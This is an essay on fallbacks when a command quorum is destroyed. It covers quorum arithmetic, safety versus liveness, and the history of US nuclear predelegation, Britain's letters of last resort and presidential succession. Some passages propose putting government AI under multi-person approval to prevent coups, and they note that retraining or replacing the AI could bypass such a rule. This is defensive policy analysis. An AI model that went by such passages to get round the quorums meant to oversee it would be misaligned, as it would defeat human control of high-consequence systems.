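# Predelegation, devolution and dead-hand systems as fallbacks when command quorums are destroyed

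## Command quorums and what can destroy them

A command quorum is a rule that at least m of n named people must approve an order before any person or machine obeys it. (In a parliament, a quorum is instead the number who must be present.) Such rules exist to stop one person from seizing control of something dangerous, but they also make the n people a target. An enemy who kills enough of them, or cuts their communications, leaves behind forces that still work but that nobody can lawfully command. Nuclear states have worried about a version of this problem since the arrival of long-range missiles and have devised several fallbacks for when the usual authority can no longer act. Some of these fallbacks give control to a single person or machine, which is a problem if the quorum was meant to prevent that. Proposals to put military and other government AI under a quorum face the same difficulty.

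### Counting approvals and losses

Suppose five officials each hold a key and an order needs approval from any three of them. Ten different groups of three can authorize it. If one official dies, four groups remain. If two die, only one group remains, and each of its members can veto any order. If a third dies, the two survivors cannot authorize anything. In general, a quorum that needs m of its n members stops working once it loses n − m + 1 of them, which here is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. An official in a bunker with no working phone line counts as lost. An official who refuses to approve an order is also lost in effect, although the quorum exists to allow such refusals.

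If m of n members must agree before the system can act, an attacker has to win over, coerce or impersonate m members to misuse it, or remove n − m + 1 to paralyse it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is six with five members, so the total rises only when members are added. Raising the threshold by one means an attacker must control one more member to misuse the system but remove one fewer to paralyse it.

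| Rule | Members needed to misuse it | Losses that block every order | Chance of a block if each member has a 10% chance of being lost | Same, at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8% | 97% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 41% | 99.8% |

The percentages assume that each member's fate is independent of the others'. On that assumption, a 3-of-5 quorum is far more likely than a lone decision-maker to survive ordinary bad luck. The advantage disappears when each member's chance of being lost reaches one half, and above that the lone decision-maker is more likely to survive. The assumption is optimistic, though, because one bomb could kill all five officials if they are in the same building. Scattering them makes their fates more independent, but the quorum then depends on communication links that an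 enemy can cut without killing anyone.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call these two kinds of protection safety and liveness. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished them as two kinds of property to be proved about a program in which several processes run at once. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, for example that a process sending messages never puts one into a storage area that is already full. A liveness property is a claim that something must eventually happen, for example that the program finishes.

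Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that have it. Their definitions come to this:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could bring the run back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch, however badly it has gone, has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

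A safety property is violated at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property has no such moment, because the required event could still happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and that the only property of both kinds is the trivial one that every possible run satisfies.

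For a command system, safety means that forces never obey an unauthorized order, and liveness means that a legitimate order eventually gets through. Forces could guarantee safety alone by ignoring every order, or liveness alone by obeying every order. The threshold m, the number of members who must approve an order, sets the balance between the two. Raising m can only shrink the set of orders that pass, because any approvals that satisfy a 4-of-5 rule also satisfy a 3-of-5 rule, but not the reverse. A higher threshold blocks some forged and rash orders, but it also blocks legitimate ones when too many members are dead or out of reach.

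Liveness formally requires only that something happen "eventually", with no deadline, and this matters a good deal in war. A quorum that reassembles after two days satisfies this definition but may still have failed at its job. Adding a deadline, such as "the order gets through within thirty minutes", makes the requirement a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, provided the states include a clock. If the order has not got through after thirty minutes, nothing that happens later can undo the failure.

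Nuclear planners work with much the same pair of ideas. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) distinguished negative control, which prevents any unauthorized use of a weapon, from positive control, which ensures that authorization can reach the forces and that they will carry it out. Negative control dominates in peacetime. Steinbruner argued that a military that kept this balance in a deep crisis would risk defeat through the destruction of its central command, and that every nuclear force therefore pursues positive control as a competing aim. Alert procedures shift the balance toward positive control. He thought that part of this shift would be spontaneous, with effects that nobody could know in advance. If he was right, a written rule about who may give orders describes the peacetime system better than the one that would exist in the hours before an attack.

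### Why put a quorum over government AI

A president or general who tries to take power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse or stall. AI systems that could do their work and obeyed one person would remove this limit. A quorum is meant to restore the possibility of refusal at the top of the chain of command. If the AI acts on a high-consequence order only when three of five named people approve it, a would-be dictator among them needs two accomplices, and each person approached might refuse or raise the alarm.

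How much this restores is debatable. Human refusal was never a dependable check, and US nuclear command leaves little room for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that military law requires service members to follow legal orders from a competent authority. It expects doubts about the legality of a nuclear order to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. A quorum with the formal power to reject an order might well be a stronger check than individual refusal.

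A quorum is more fragile, though. The power to refuse orders used to be spread across thousands of soldiers and clerks, too many for an enemy to remove quickly. A quorum gives that power to a handful of people whose names, or at least offices, an enemy can learn. A quorum rule also covers only what it is written to cover. Someone who can retrain or replace the AI does not need to send it an order, so a rule meant to stop a coup has to apply to changes in the AI as well as to commands.

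### Decapitation

A decapitation attack is meant to kill or isolate the people who can give orders, so that their forces never receive any. The Cold War fear of such an attack came partly from how quickly missiles could arrive. According to the Congressional Research Service, long-range missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to the coast might take half as long. Detecting the attack, holding the emergency conference and transmitting orders use up some of that time. Some analysts estimate that a president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide.

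The command posts were also vulnerable. *The Three-Body Problem*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, recounts how successive US administrations examined the system and were dismayed. A Defense Nuclear Agency study from the years of the Soviet nuclear build-up concluded that a massive Soviet attack would destroy most fixed land-based command centres, including the alternates, whatever the alert status of US forces. Later planners worried in particular about a submarine-launched missile on a flattened trajectory, which could hit Washington with very little warning.

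Some of the most telling evidence comes from peacetime drills. In February 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, tested the plan for evacuating the government. The president's helicopter arrived late, and the organizers could not find most of the officials due to be evacuated. In an exercise later that year Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, tried to gather the regional commanders and the Joint Chiefs on one secure call, but several commanders failed to reach their secure phones in the time allowed. The commanders and chiefs were there to advise and carry out orders, so their absence did not legally block anything. If the rules had required their approval, a 5-of-5 rule or anything close to it would have done badly.

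How large an attack would it take? Steinbruner's answer in 1986 was that between 1 and 5 percent of either superpower's nuclear weapons, aimed at the purpose, could incapacitate the other side's command system, and that 1 percent was probably enough. For an arsenal of 10,000 warheads that is 100. He gave the range as depending on whose estimates one used and did not show the calculation, so it is best read as an informed order of magnitude. Others were similarly alarmed. The Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* described a report that the analyst Bruce Blair had prepared for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Blair had apparently found the communications system frighteningly vulnerable to a decapitation strike. (The "apparently" is the newspaper's own.)

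Steinbruner expected a substantial number of weapons to survive even a dedicated attack, but not the organization needed to direct them. The Congressional Research Service likewise points out that bombers can leave their bases early and that missiles on submarines might survive an attack on US territory, which would let a president wait before responding. Waiting helps only if someone with authority is still alive and able to communicate with the forces afterward. The fallbacks are meant for cases where weapons survive but no one with authority can direct them.

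### The fallbacks

There are six main ones, and real systems combine them.

- Predelegation gives subordinates authority in advance, for use under stated conditions; the National Security Archive (2020) has collected declassified US documents on arrangements of this kind for nuclear weapons.
- Succession passes an office to the next person in a fixed order.
- Devolution transfers an organization's authority and functions to other staff at another site.
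- A dead hand is a system that starts or enables retaliation when it detects an attack and has lost contact with the leadership, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter was built to do.
- Stand-down is a rule that high-consequence functions stop when the quorum is lost.
- Refilling replaces lost members with alternates and keeps the number of required approvals the same.

Each fallback has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a holder, which has authority afterwards. The holder may be a person, a group, a machine or, under a stand-down, nobody. A designer can choose the trigger and the holder separately, although arguments about fallbacks often treat them as one choice. For example, after an hour of silence from the capital, authority could pass to a general or a newly sworn-in successor, or everything could be switched off. The general could instead take charge only after sensors had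 confirmed nuclear explosions on home soil.

The trigger and the choice of holder also fail in different ways. A poor trigger activates the fallback when the leaders are alive but out of contact, or fails to activate it when they are dead. A poor choice of holder causes harm even when the trigger works correctly. Single-point authority, in which one person or machine can issue an order that the forces will obey, is a fault in the choice of holder, so better sensors or communications cannot remove it.

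### One president, no quorum

Most of the record concerns nuclear weapons, and US nuclear command has no quorum at the top. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated January 2026) describes perhaps 250 ground, air and space systems that support the authority of one person, the president. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would join an emergency conference and give advice. The president doesn't need their agreement or that of Congress to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness".

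The source of this power is less settled than its extent. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, counts sole authority among the measures meant to guard against rogue commanders and against mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers, but it does not protect against the president.

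Critics want the president to share the decision to use nuclear weapons when the United States would strike first, the case covered by bills such as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025. Those who argue for a role for Congress accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult it. Their proposals would therefore still leave one person in command when decapitation is most likely.

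In the arithmetic above, sole authority is a 1-of-1 rule, so an attacker needs to corrupt or kill only one person. The nuclear record is therefore informative about what happens when a single decision-maker disappears, and about how communications fail under attack. It contains less about partial loss. When a president dies, a successor can fill the vacant office. A 3-of-5 quorum that has lost three members still has two properly appointed members, who are one approval short of being able to act. The designers of a quorum over AI have to decide in advance whether those two may appoint a third, may act as a pair, or must wait.

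## The case for predelegation, or giving commanders authority in advance

From 1956 onwards, American presidents told senior commanders in advance when they could use nuclear weapons without asking, in case the president was killed or cut off in a war. Dwight Eisenhower, who began the practice, accepted the argument for it fairly readily, then spent more than two years trying to narrow the instructions.

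### The argument for acting without the president

Predelegation is meant to reduce what an attacker gains by killing the leadership. Steinbruner estimated that doing so would take few warheads, but it achieves little if the surviving forces can still retaliate. With predelegation, an attacker has to silence the commanders as well as the president.

Predelegation makes a response to an attack more likely, but it also raises the risk of a disastrous mistake. As a rough illustration, suppose seven commanders may each act alone once the president is gone. Under this 1-of-7 rule, an attacker must remove all seven to prevent a response. If each has a 70% chance of dying or losing contact, independently of the others, all seven fail about 8% of the time, compared with 70% for a lone president. But one commander is enough for a disastrous mistake, and if each has a 1% chance of acting wrongly in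 a crisis, the chance that at least one will do so is nearly 7%.

A more practical argument for predelegation was that authorization could take too long. In March 1956 the secretary of defense warned Eisenhower that a practice alert the previous June had revealed possible serious delays in authorizing the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, to hand weapons in its custody to the military in an emergency (Department of Defense, 1956). This was with officials working normally and no attack under way. The secretary added that a transfer of custody did not imply authority to use the weapons, but a similar delay in authorizing their use would matter even more to a pilot closing on a Soviet bomber. Missiles then made the problem worse. According to a recollection in the National Security Archive's files, defense officials in the 1950s expected a president to have at least three or four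 hours to decide, and the figure gradually fell to 15 minutes.

Supporters could also point out that a predelegated decision is still a human one. A general who has lost contact with Washington can ask whether the explosions were real, who caused them and how large a response makes sense. One official applied this reasoning to Western Europe, according to a conversation record in the National Security Archive. He thought governments would have to leave NATO's supreme commander some discretion to judge whether an attack required action before consultation could finish. But no commander has ever had to make such a judgment. Ashton Carter (1985), later a US secretary of defense, wrote that some uncertainty about command in a nuclear war would always remain, however good the equipment and training, because the circumstances would be unprecedented.

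The argument from deterrence is weaker in the American case because predelegation can deter only an attacker who knows about it, or at least suspects it. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. William Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, found what may be the earliest published reference to them in a 1983 article. Documentary proof came only with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Soviet planners may well have guessed that the instructions existed, and a guess might have been enough to deter them. But the secrecy suggests that Eisenhower cared more about being able to respond than about making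 that ability known.

### Air defence, 1956

On 18 April 1956 Eisenhower approved an "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense", in which "expenditure" meant use. The best summary is *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, which James Lay wrote in September 1958 as executive secretary of the National Security Council. Under specified conditions, American forces could use nuclear weapons against an air attack over the United States, its territories and possessions, and the coastal air defence identification zones, the offshore airspace where approaching aircraft must identify themselves. Censors have removed another item from Lay's list, along with a phrase that may have described who held the authority.

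Revised procedures for intercepting and engaging hostile aircraft followed in December 1956, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's later *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The authorization survived every later revision of the wider instructions, and in 1968 the Pentagon was still reminding commanders that they had it.

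Air defence was the easiest case for predelegation because the targets were bombers, and a mistake would not by itself destroy a Soviet city. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said Eisenhower considered the decision a "very much less serious matter" when the weapons would hit only military forces. But the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes war plans for the widespread use of thousands of air-defence weapons. Many would have exploded over or near the country they were protecting, and a false alarm could have triggered their first use.

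### The wider authorization, 1957

Commanders abroad were already planning for authority they did not yet have. In November 1956, Far East Command expected its commander to receive permission to use atomic weapons in his theatre once hostilities began on a large enough scale, according to a command document reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Standing Operating Procedure No. 1 for Atomic Operations* (1956).

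Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization on 22 May 1957. A February draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb, 1957), started from the existing policy that the president would decide on any advance authorization. A week before the approval, Smith and Bowie (1957) of the State Department advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, to accept predelegation to the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, for cases where a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president.

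By Lay's account, the new authorization kept the air-defence provisions and added three things:

- defence of the United States against attack by sea, in its own territory and adjacent international waters;
- defence of American forces in foreign territory and international waters against attacking forces of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc";
- action after a nuclear attack on the continental United States, which the later instructions call retaliation.

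Authority could extend, where necessary and appropriate, as far down as the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, such as the Seventh Army in Europe. The authorization could not take effect until the Defense Department had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them.

### Eisenhower's doubts

The drafting took until 1959, partly because of concerns about allies. An American general who used nuclear weapons from a base in Britain or West Germany would be deciding for the host country as well. At a meeting on 27 June 1958, Eisenhower agreed that commanders must not violate existing or future agreements with host governments. Lay noticed that the original text had required the consent of the country whose territory was involved, while the new wording required it only if the agreements did.

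Dulles feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would then restrict nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. The State Department had also raised the political advantage of keeping control with the president, but Dulles did not press the point. Eisenhower worried about how far down authority would go. He said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that a rapid response might require more delegation.

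Eisenhower seems to have held two views about retaliation. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a 1958 conversation about who should have custody of the larger weapons. He said that officers could respond tactically to an attack, but that the big weapons were for "great retaliatory action", which was not for the military to authorize. Yet the document he had approved in 1957 provided for commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the United States. Most likely he was thinking of the normal case, in which someone could reach him, but the exception still let commanders make the largest decision.

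On 10 September 1958, Eisenhower and Gordon Gray, his special assistant for national security, spent an hour and a half on the draft, according to Gray's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*. Gray worked from Lay's list of doubtful passages. The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or its major forces, and gave the example of a submarine trying to enter a major American harbour submerged. Eisenhower flatly rejected the example. He said there were other ways of dealing with a submarine, and compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea.

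Another paragraph would have let commanders strike every part of an attacking force, including parts inside Sino-Soviet territory. Lay had pointed out that with long-range weapons this might amount to retaliation. Eisenhower thought the paragraph far too broad. He did not want commanders to be able to answer an attack on American forces abroad with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union if the continental United States was not involved or threatened.

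He was also unwilling to let a commander retaliate without a specified way to confirm that a nuclear attack had happened. He brought up Orson Welles's 1938 *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast, which some listeners mistook for news. He insisted on personally approving which commanders would have the authority to retaliate. He also tightened the general condition for using that authority, so that commanders could act alone only when the urgency of time and circumstances "clearly" did not permit a decision by the president.

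The draft allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft engaged in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet bloc. Lay had asked what would happen if it belonged to a Middle Eastern country, a question that Gray's record leaves out.

Eisenhower was still unhappy in December. At a meeting on the 19th, recorded in another Office of the Historian *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray answered that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, nuclear or not. Eisenhower imagined a submarine putting two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and wondered whether the commander would suddenly decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also said he did not want anyone to start a major war over an incident like the sinking of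 the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft attacked in China in 1937. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, assured him that the document only set out principles and that he would approve each commander's instructions separately. Eisenhower kept the letter to think about it.

A plan to disperse weapons to overseas bases also came up at that meeting. Eisenhower said he felt there was an "increasing lack of control" over the weapons. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal reduced control but said that weapons stored elsewhere might not arrive in time. Eisenhower approved the plan.

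Nearly all of these objections concern the conditions for using the authority rather than the commanders who hold it. Burr concluded that Eisenhower had great confidence that his top commanders would stay within their instructions. Eisenhower feared that vague wording or bad information would mislead them. A president with less faith in his generals would have needed different safeguards, because precise wording cannot restrain a commander who intends to ignore it.

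### The instructions of 1959

The National Security Archive dates Eisenhower's approval of the predelegation instructions to early 1959. He approved them subject to revision, and the revisions continued until May 1960. In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, that he did not want to give commanders "license". He wanted Gates to meet them in person and make sure they agreed on the letter and spirit of the instructions.

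Around December the Joint Chiefs prepared separate instructions for each commander. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* calls the officers with this power Authorizing Commanders. They included the commanders of Strategic Air Command and of the Atlantic and European commands. Each could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States or its forces, but only if there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or "other person empowered to act in his stead". The powers differed somewhat between commands. The declassified list in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* covers defending American forces abroad and retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, while Strategic Air Command's list also includes defending against attack by sea.

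The examples of an attack were now more serious than a submarine entering a harbour. They included a submarine launching missiles at the United States, attacks by missiles or bombers on a major American force, a major assault on an area that such a force occupied abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States. Apart from mentioning missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks overseas. Burr points out that the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons if Warsaw Pact armies overran American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery. NATO's war plans at the time also called for early nuclear use in a major battle for Central Europe.

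The condition for retaliating against an attack on the American homeland was stricter. The president kept the decision unless it had become impossible for him and the responsible defence officials to communicate. The Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would otherwise know about as much as the Pentagon did about how strong the attack was and who had launched it.

The authority also lasted only until a commander could communicate with the president or a lawful substitute. The Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Restoring contact could therefore still stop an air strike after takeoff, though not a missile already in flight.

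One passage in the Atlantic commander's instructions may not have met Eisenhower's demand for proof. The commander had to use every available means to find out whether an attack had occurred, including channels he had identified ahead of time. Once he had established that communication was impossible, he could *assume* that the United States had been attacked. A dead telephone line was not enough by itself, but he could treat prolonged silence as evidence of an attack. The section on retaliation refers back to an authentication procedure that appears to be this same one, although heavy deletions make it hard to be certain. If so, the rule was weaker than what Eisenhower had asked for in September 1958, when he wanted it to be very clear that the commander in fact *knew*.

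### Kennedy, locks and an aircraft

John F. Kennedy inherited these arrangements from Eisenhower. On 30 January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office, Bundy sent him a memorandum on "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review", which the Office of the Historian's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* lists. The National Security Archive includes the memorandum in a collection of predelegation documents, so Bundy presumably had Eisenhower's instructions in mind.

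In an interview reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said he had helped to alert Bundy. He recalled briefing him, in Bundy's first month in office, on the nuclear war plans and problems such as the delegation of authority to theatre commanders. He said that Kennedy did not know about the plans at the start, and that what he had copied was mostly his own notes, with some verbatim excerpts. The website adds that numerous field-level commanders had the power to start a nuclear war.

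The declassified instructions support Ellsberg's account of delegation to theatre commanders, which he described as fact when the government still kept most of the details secret. It is harder to establish whether many officers further down also received this authority. Eisenhower's rules allowed delegation no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, and he wanted to approve any delegation at that level himself. A theatre commander might have gone further in practice, and Ellsberg, as a visiting analyst, could have learned of it when officials in Washington had not. But he was recalling this more than half a century later, as a committed opponent of the war plans. His account is a good reason to doubt that commanders always kept to the written limits, but it cannot show how many ignored them.

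Others at the time were similarly uneasy. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reposts National Security Archive material, quotes an official named Pender on a paper about nuclear weapons in the field. The paper's general tone left him feeling that units would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president. In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened, Kennedy asked for urgent attention to strengthening control over NATO's nuclear weapons.

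Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force, and a National Security Archive commentary describes him as having tacitly reaffirmed them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, however, he overrode the general rules for the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. According to History News Network, Paul Nitze of the Pentagon protested that the crews were already thoroughly trained not to fire, but Kennedy told him to send the order again anyway. Within an hour, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs instructed the NATO commander to make certain that nobody fired the Jupiters without specific authorization from the president.

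An order like that depends on people obeying it, whereas a permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a weapon from detonating unless someone has entered the right code. The memoranda listed in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* give an idea of how quickly the project moved. One from June 1962 covers permissive links for weapons in NATO, one from March 1963 gives the project the highest national priority, and one from August 1963 covers a link for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States.

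Locks on the weapons complicate predelegation, because a commander with written authority still needs the codes. If only Washington has them, destroying Washington leaves commanders unable to use their weapons. If the commanders have the codes too, the locks still stop thieves and disobedient subordinates, but not the commanders. Whoever decides where the codes are kept therefore decides who can actually use the weapons. Splitting each code between two officers would create a quorum of two, but either officer's death could then block the order.

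Strategic Air Command's airborne command post, known as Looking Glass, carried a general and staff who could take over if bombs destroyed the headquarters on the ground. This gave an officer with the right to order a launch a better chance of surviving and reaching the forces, but it did not settle who had that right. Better communications could also reduce the need for predelegation by keeping presidents and commanders in touch for longer. The United States spent money on this, though Carter estimated in 1985 that command, control, communications and intelligence together took only about a tenth of the budget for strategic forces.

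### Furtherance

Lyndon Johnson reviewed the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, with the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) draws on a White House aide's notes of the meeting. If commanders could not reach the president, authority went to the vice president or, if there was none, to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. The instructions therefore relied on commanders contacting a lawful substitute for the president, but the people who approved the instructions had the wrong substitute in mind.

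Johnson approved the updated text on 26 March, understanding it to be basically what Eisenhower had approved. Bundy (1964) gave him a short account of it that September in *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons*.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What the commander may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
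| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

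The rules were strictest where a mistake would kill the most civilians. They also left much to commanders' judgment. To destroy a submarine before it fired, a commander had to decide that an attack was imminent, a question similar to the one about the submerged submarine that had annoyed Eisenhower in 1958. An officer whose headquarters was under fire could reasonably conclude that further attempts to telephone Washington would endanger his command.

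When Bundy wrote his summary, Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent in that year's election, had talked publicly about predelegation, and Johnson had denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. The denial seems unlikely to have helped deterrence, since Johnson himself was telling Moscow that his commanders could not act alone.

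Four years later Johnson's advisers recommended substantial changes. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records their discussion on 14 October. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, explained that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or nobody could find him. The new orders would allow a limited response against just one of them, since the attack might be small or accidental. They would also make the response to a conventional attack conventional instead of nuclear. Clifford also wanted to add a second document summarizing agreements with allies. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous." The military chiefs present agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

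Burr describes the earlier plan as an automatic response. It left little choice, but no machine was involved, and a commander still had to give the order. There is also a mismatch with Bundy's summary, which mentions retaliation against the Soviet Union but not China. The war plan may explain this. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, of 1960, called for a massive attack on all the Soviet bloc's targets and on China. A later version allowed the president to withhold the attack from particular countries, but Burr infers that the 1964 instructions contained no explicit provision for sparing China. Without a living president to limit the attack, the default was therefore the whole plan.

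Burr sees the rule on conventional attacks as a step toward a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. It was a modest step, because it limited only commanders acting on their own, and a living president could still order the use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war. To explain why the revision came so late, he points to the growth of Soviet forces during the 1960s, which had made an all-out American strike close to suicidal. He found no document that explains why McNamara, who had pressed for more flexible plans for years, did not secure the revision earlier.

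The revised instructions also arranged for a commander's "personal authority" to use nuclear weapons to pass to someone else if he died or was otherwise unavailable. This applied to the heads of continental air defence, Strategic Air Command, and the Pacific and European commands. An attacker would have had to find and kill their replacements as well. But each replacement was another officer who might have to decide alone, probably with less preparation than the commander whom Gates or his successors had briefed.

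The commanders received their briefings on 4 November 1968, and the instructions took effect soon afterwards, on a date that censors removed. Johnson's staff apparently passed the papers to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's incoming national security adviser. The available documents do not show whether Nixon changed anything. When Burr wrote in 2012, the public record did not show whether predelegation survived in some form or had given way to plans to keep a lawful successor alive.

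### Britain's letters

British practice had to account for American predelegation as well as Britain's own forces. On 7 June 1958, Murphy and Dean (1958) signed an agreement for the two governments on the steps to take before nuclear retaliatory forces based in the United Kingdom went into action. They also agreed to extend the procedures, after consulting NATO's supreme commander, to all retaliatory forces in the country, including tactical bombers. For an American commander in Britain, these were the kind of "agreements or understandings" that his instructions required him to respect. The procedures protected Britain from a decision made without it, as long as someone in London could still be consulted.

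Britain uses another method for its submarines, the letters of last resort. *A Nuclear Error*, a page on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, describes them as the prime minister's written orders telling submarine commanders what to do if an enemy nuclear strike has destroyed the government. An American commander under Eisenhower's instructions had to judge whether the conditions for acting existed and how to respond. A British captain whose letter contains a definite order has to establish only that the government is gone. If the prime minister leaves the choice to the captain, the letter becomes predelegation in the American sense.

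A definite order lets an elected leader make the gravest decision calmly and in advance, but the prime minister has to make it without knowing who will attack, how heavily, or whether by accident. Clifford wanted the Furtherance orders rewritten in 1968 for a similar reason. They prescribed one enormous response to attacks that might have been small or mistaken. American officials could revise their instructions while the president was alive, but a submarine captain who opens the letter has nobody left to ask for a revision.

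## The case for succession and devolution by law

Laws of succession name in advance who will take over an office, so a commander rarely has to act alone for lack of a living superior he can reach.

Much of the appeal of succession by law is that a long line is less likely to be lost entirely. The American presidential line runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (usually the majority party's longest-serving senator), and then up to fifteen cabinet secretaries, which makes nineteen people including the president. If each had a 70% chance of being lost in an attack, independently of the others, the chance of losing all nineteen would be about 0.1%, compared with 8% for the seven predelegated commanders. Unlike a group of such commanders, a line of succession gives only one person authority at a time, however long it is. The assumption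 of independence is optimistic, though, since most of the nineteen work within a few miles of each other.

A public list also lets everyone know whom to obey. An officer who receives a call from an unfamiliar person claiming to be president can check the claim against a statute. Very few people could have checked a claim to authority under the secret predelegation instructions. If two people claim the same office, a court can decide between them, although it may take years. The disadvantage is that an enemy can read the list too.

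### The presidential line

Congress has passed three succession acts, each setting a different order after the vice president. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Continuity of Government* explains that the second replaced congressional leaders with members of the cabinet. Harry Truman, who had been vice president for less than three months when Franklin Roosevelt died, thought congressional leaders had a better claim to the presidency than cabinet secretaries because voters had elected them. The 1947 Act, which is still in force, restored the Speaker and the president pro tempore and placed them ahead of the cabinet.

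The Act applies when neither a president nor a vice president can serve because of death, resignation, removal, inability or failure to qualify. The Speaker then acts as president, but the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) requires the Speaker to resign first from the speakership and the House. Under the same section, cabinet secretaries qualify only if the Senate confirmed them before succession reached the cabinet and they are not under impeachment by the House.

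The secretary of defense is on this list, after the secretaries of state and the treasury. The Pentagon has its own line of succession. If the secretary dies, the deputy secretary takes over the department and can pass on a president's orders, but cannot give orders reserved for the president. Confusion between the two lines may explain why Johnson and the Joint Chiefs had the wrong substitute in mind in 1964.

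The Act weakens its main advantage by letting a congressional leader displace a cabinet member who is acting as president, which specialists call "bumping". If an attack killed the president, the vice president and both congressional leaders, the secretary of state would become acting president, but the House could then elect a new Speaker who could take over. Neale (2020), in *Presidential Succession*, a report for Congress, asks whether bumping would serve the country well, whether a Speaker from the other party would overturn the voters' choice of president, and whether congressional leaders count as "officers", which matters because the Constitution requires Congress to choose an officer.

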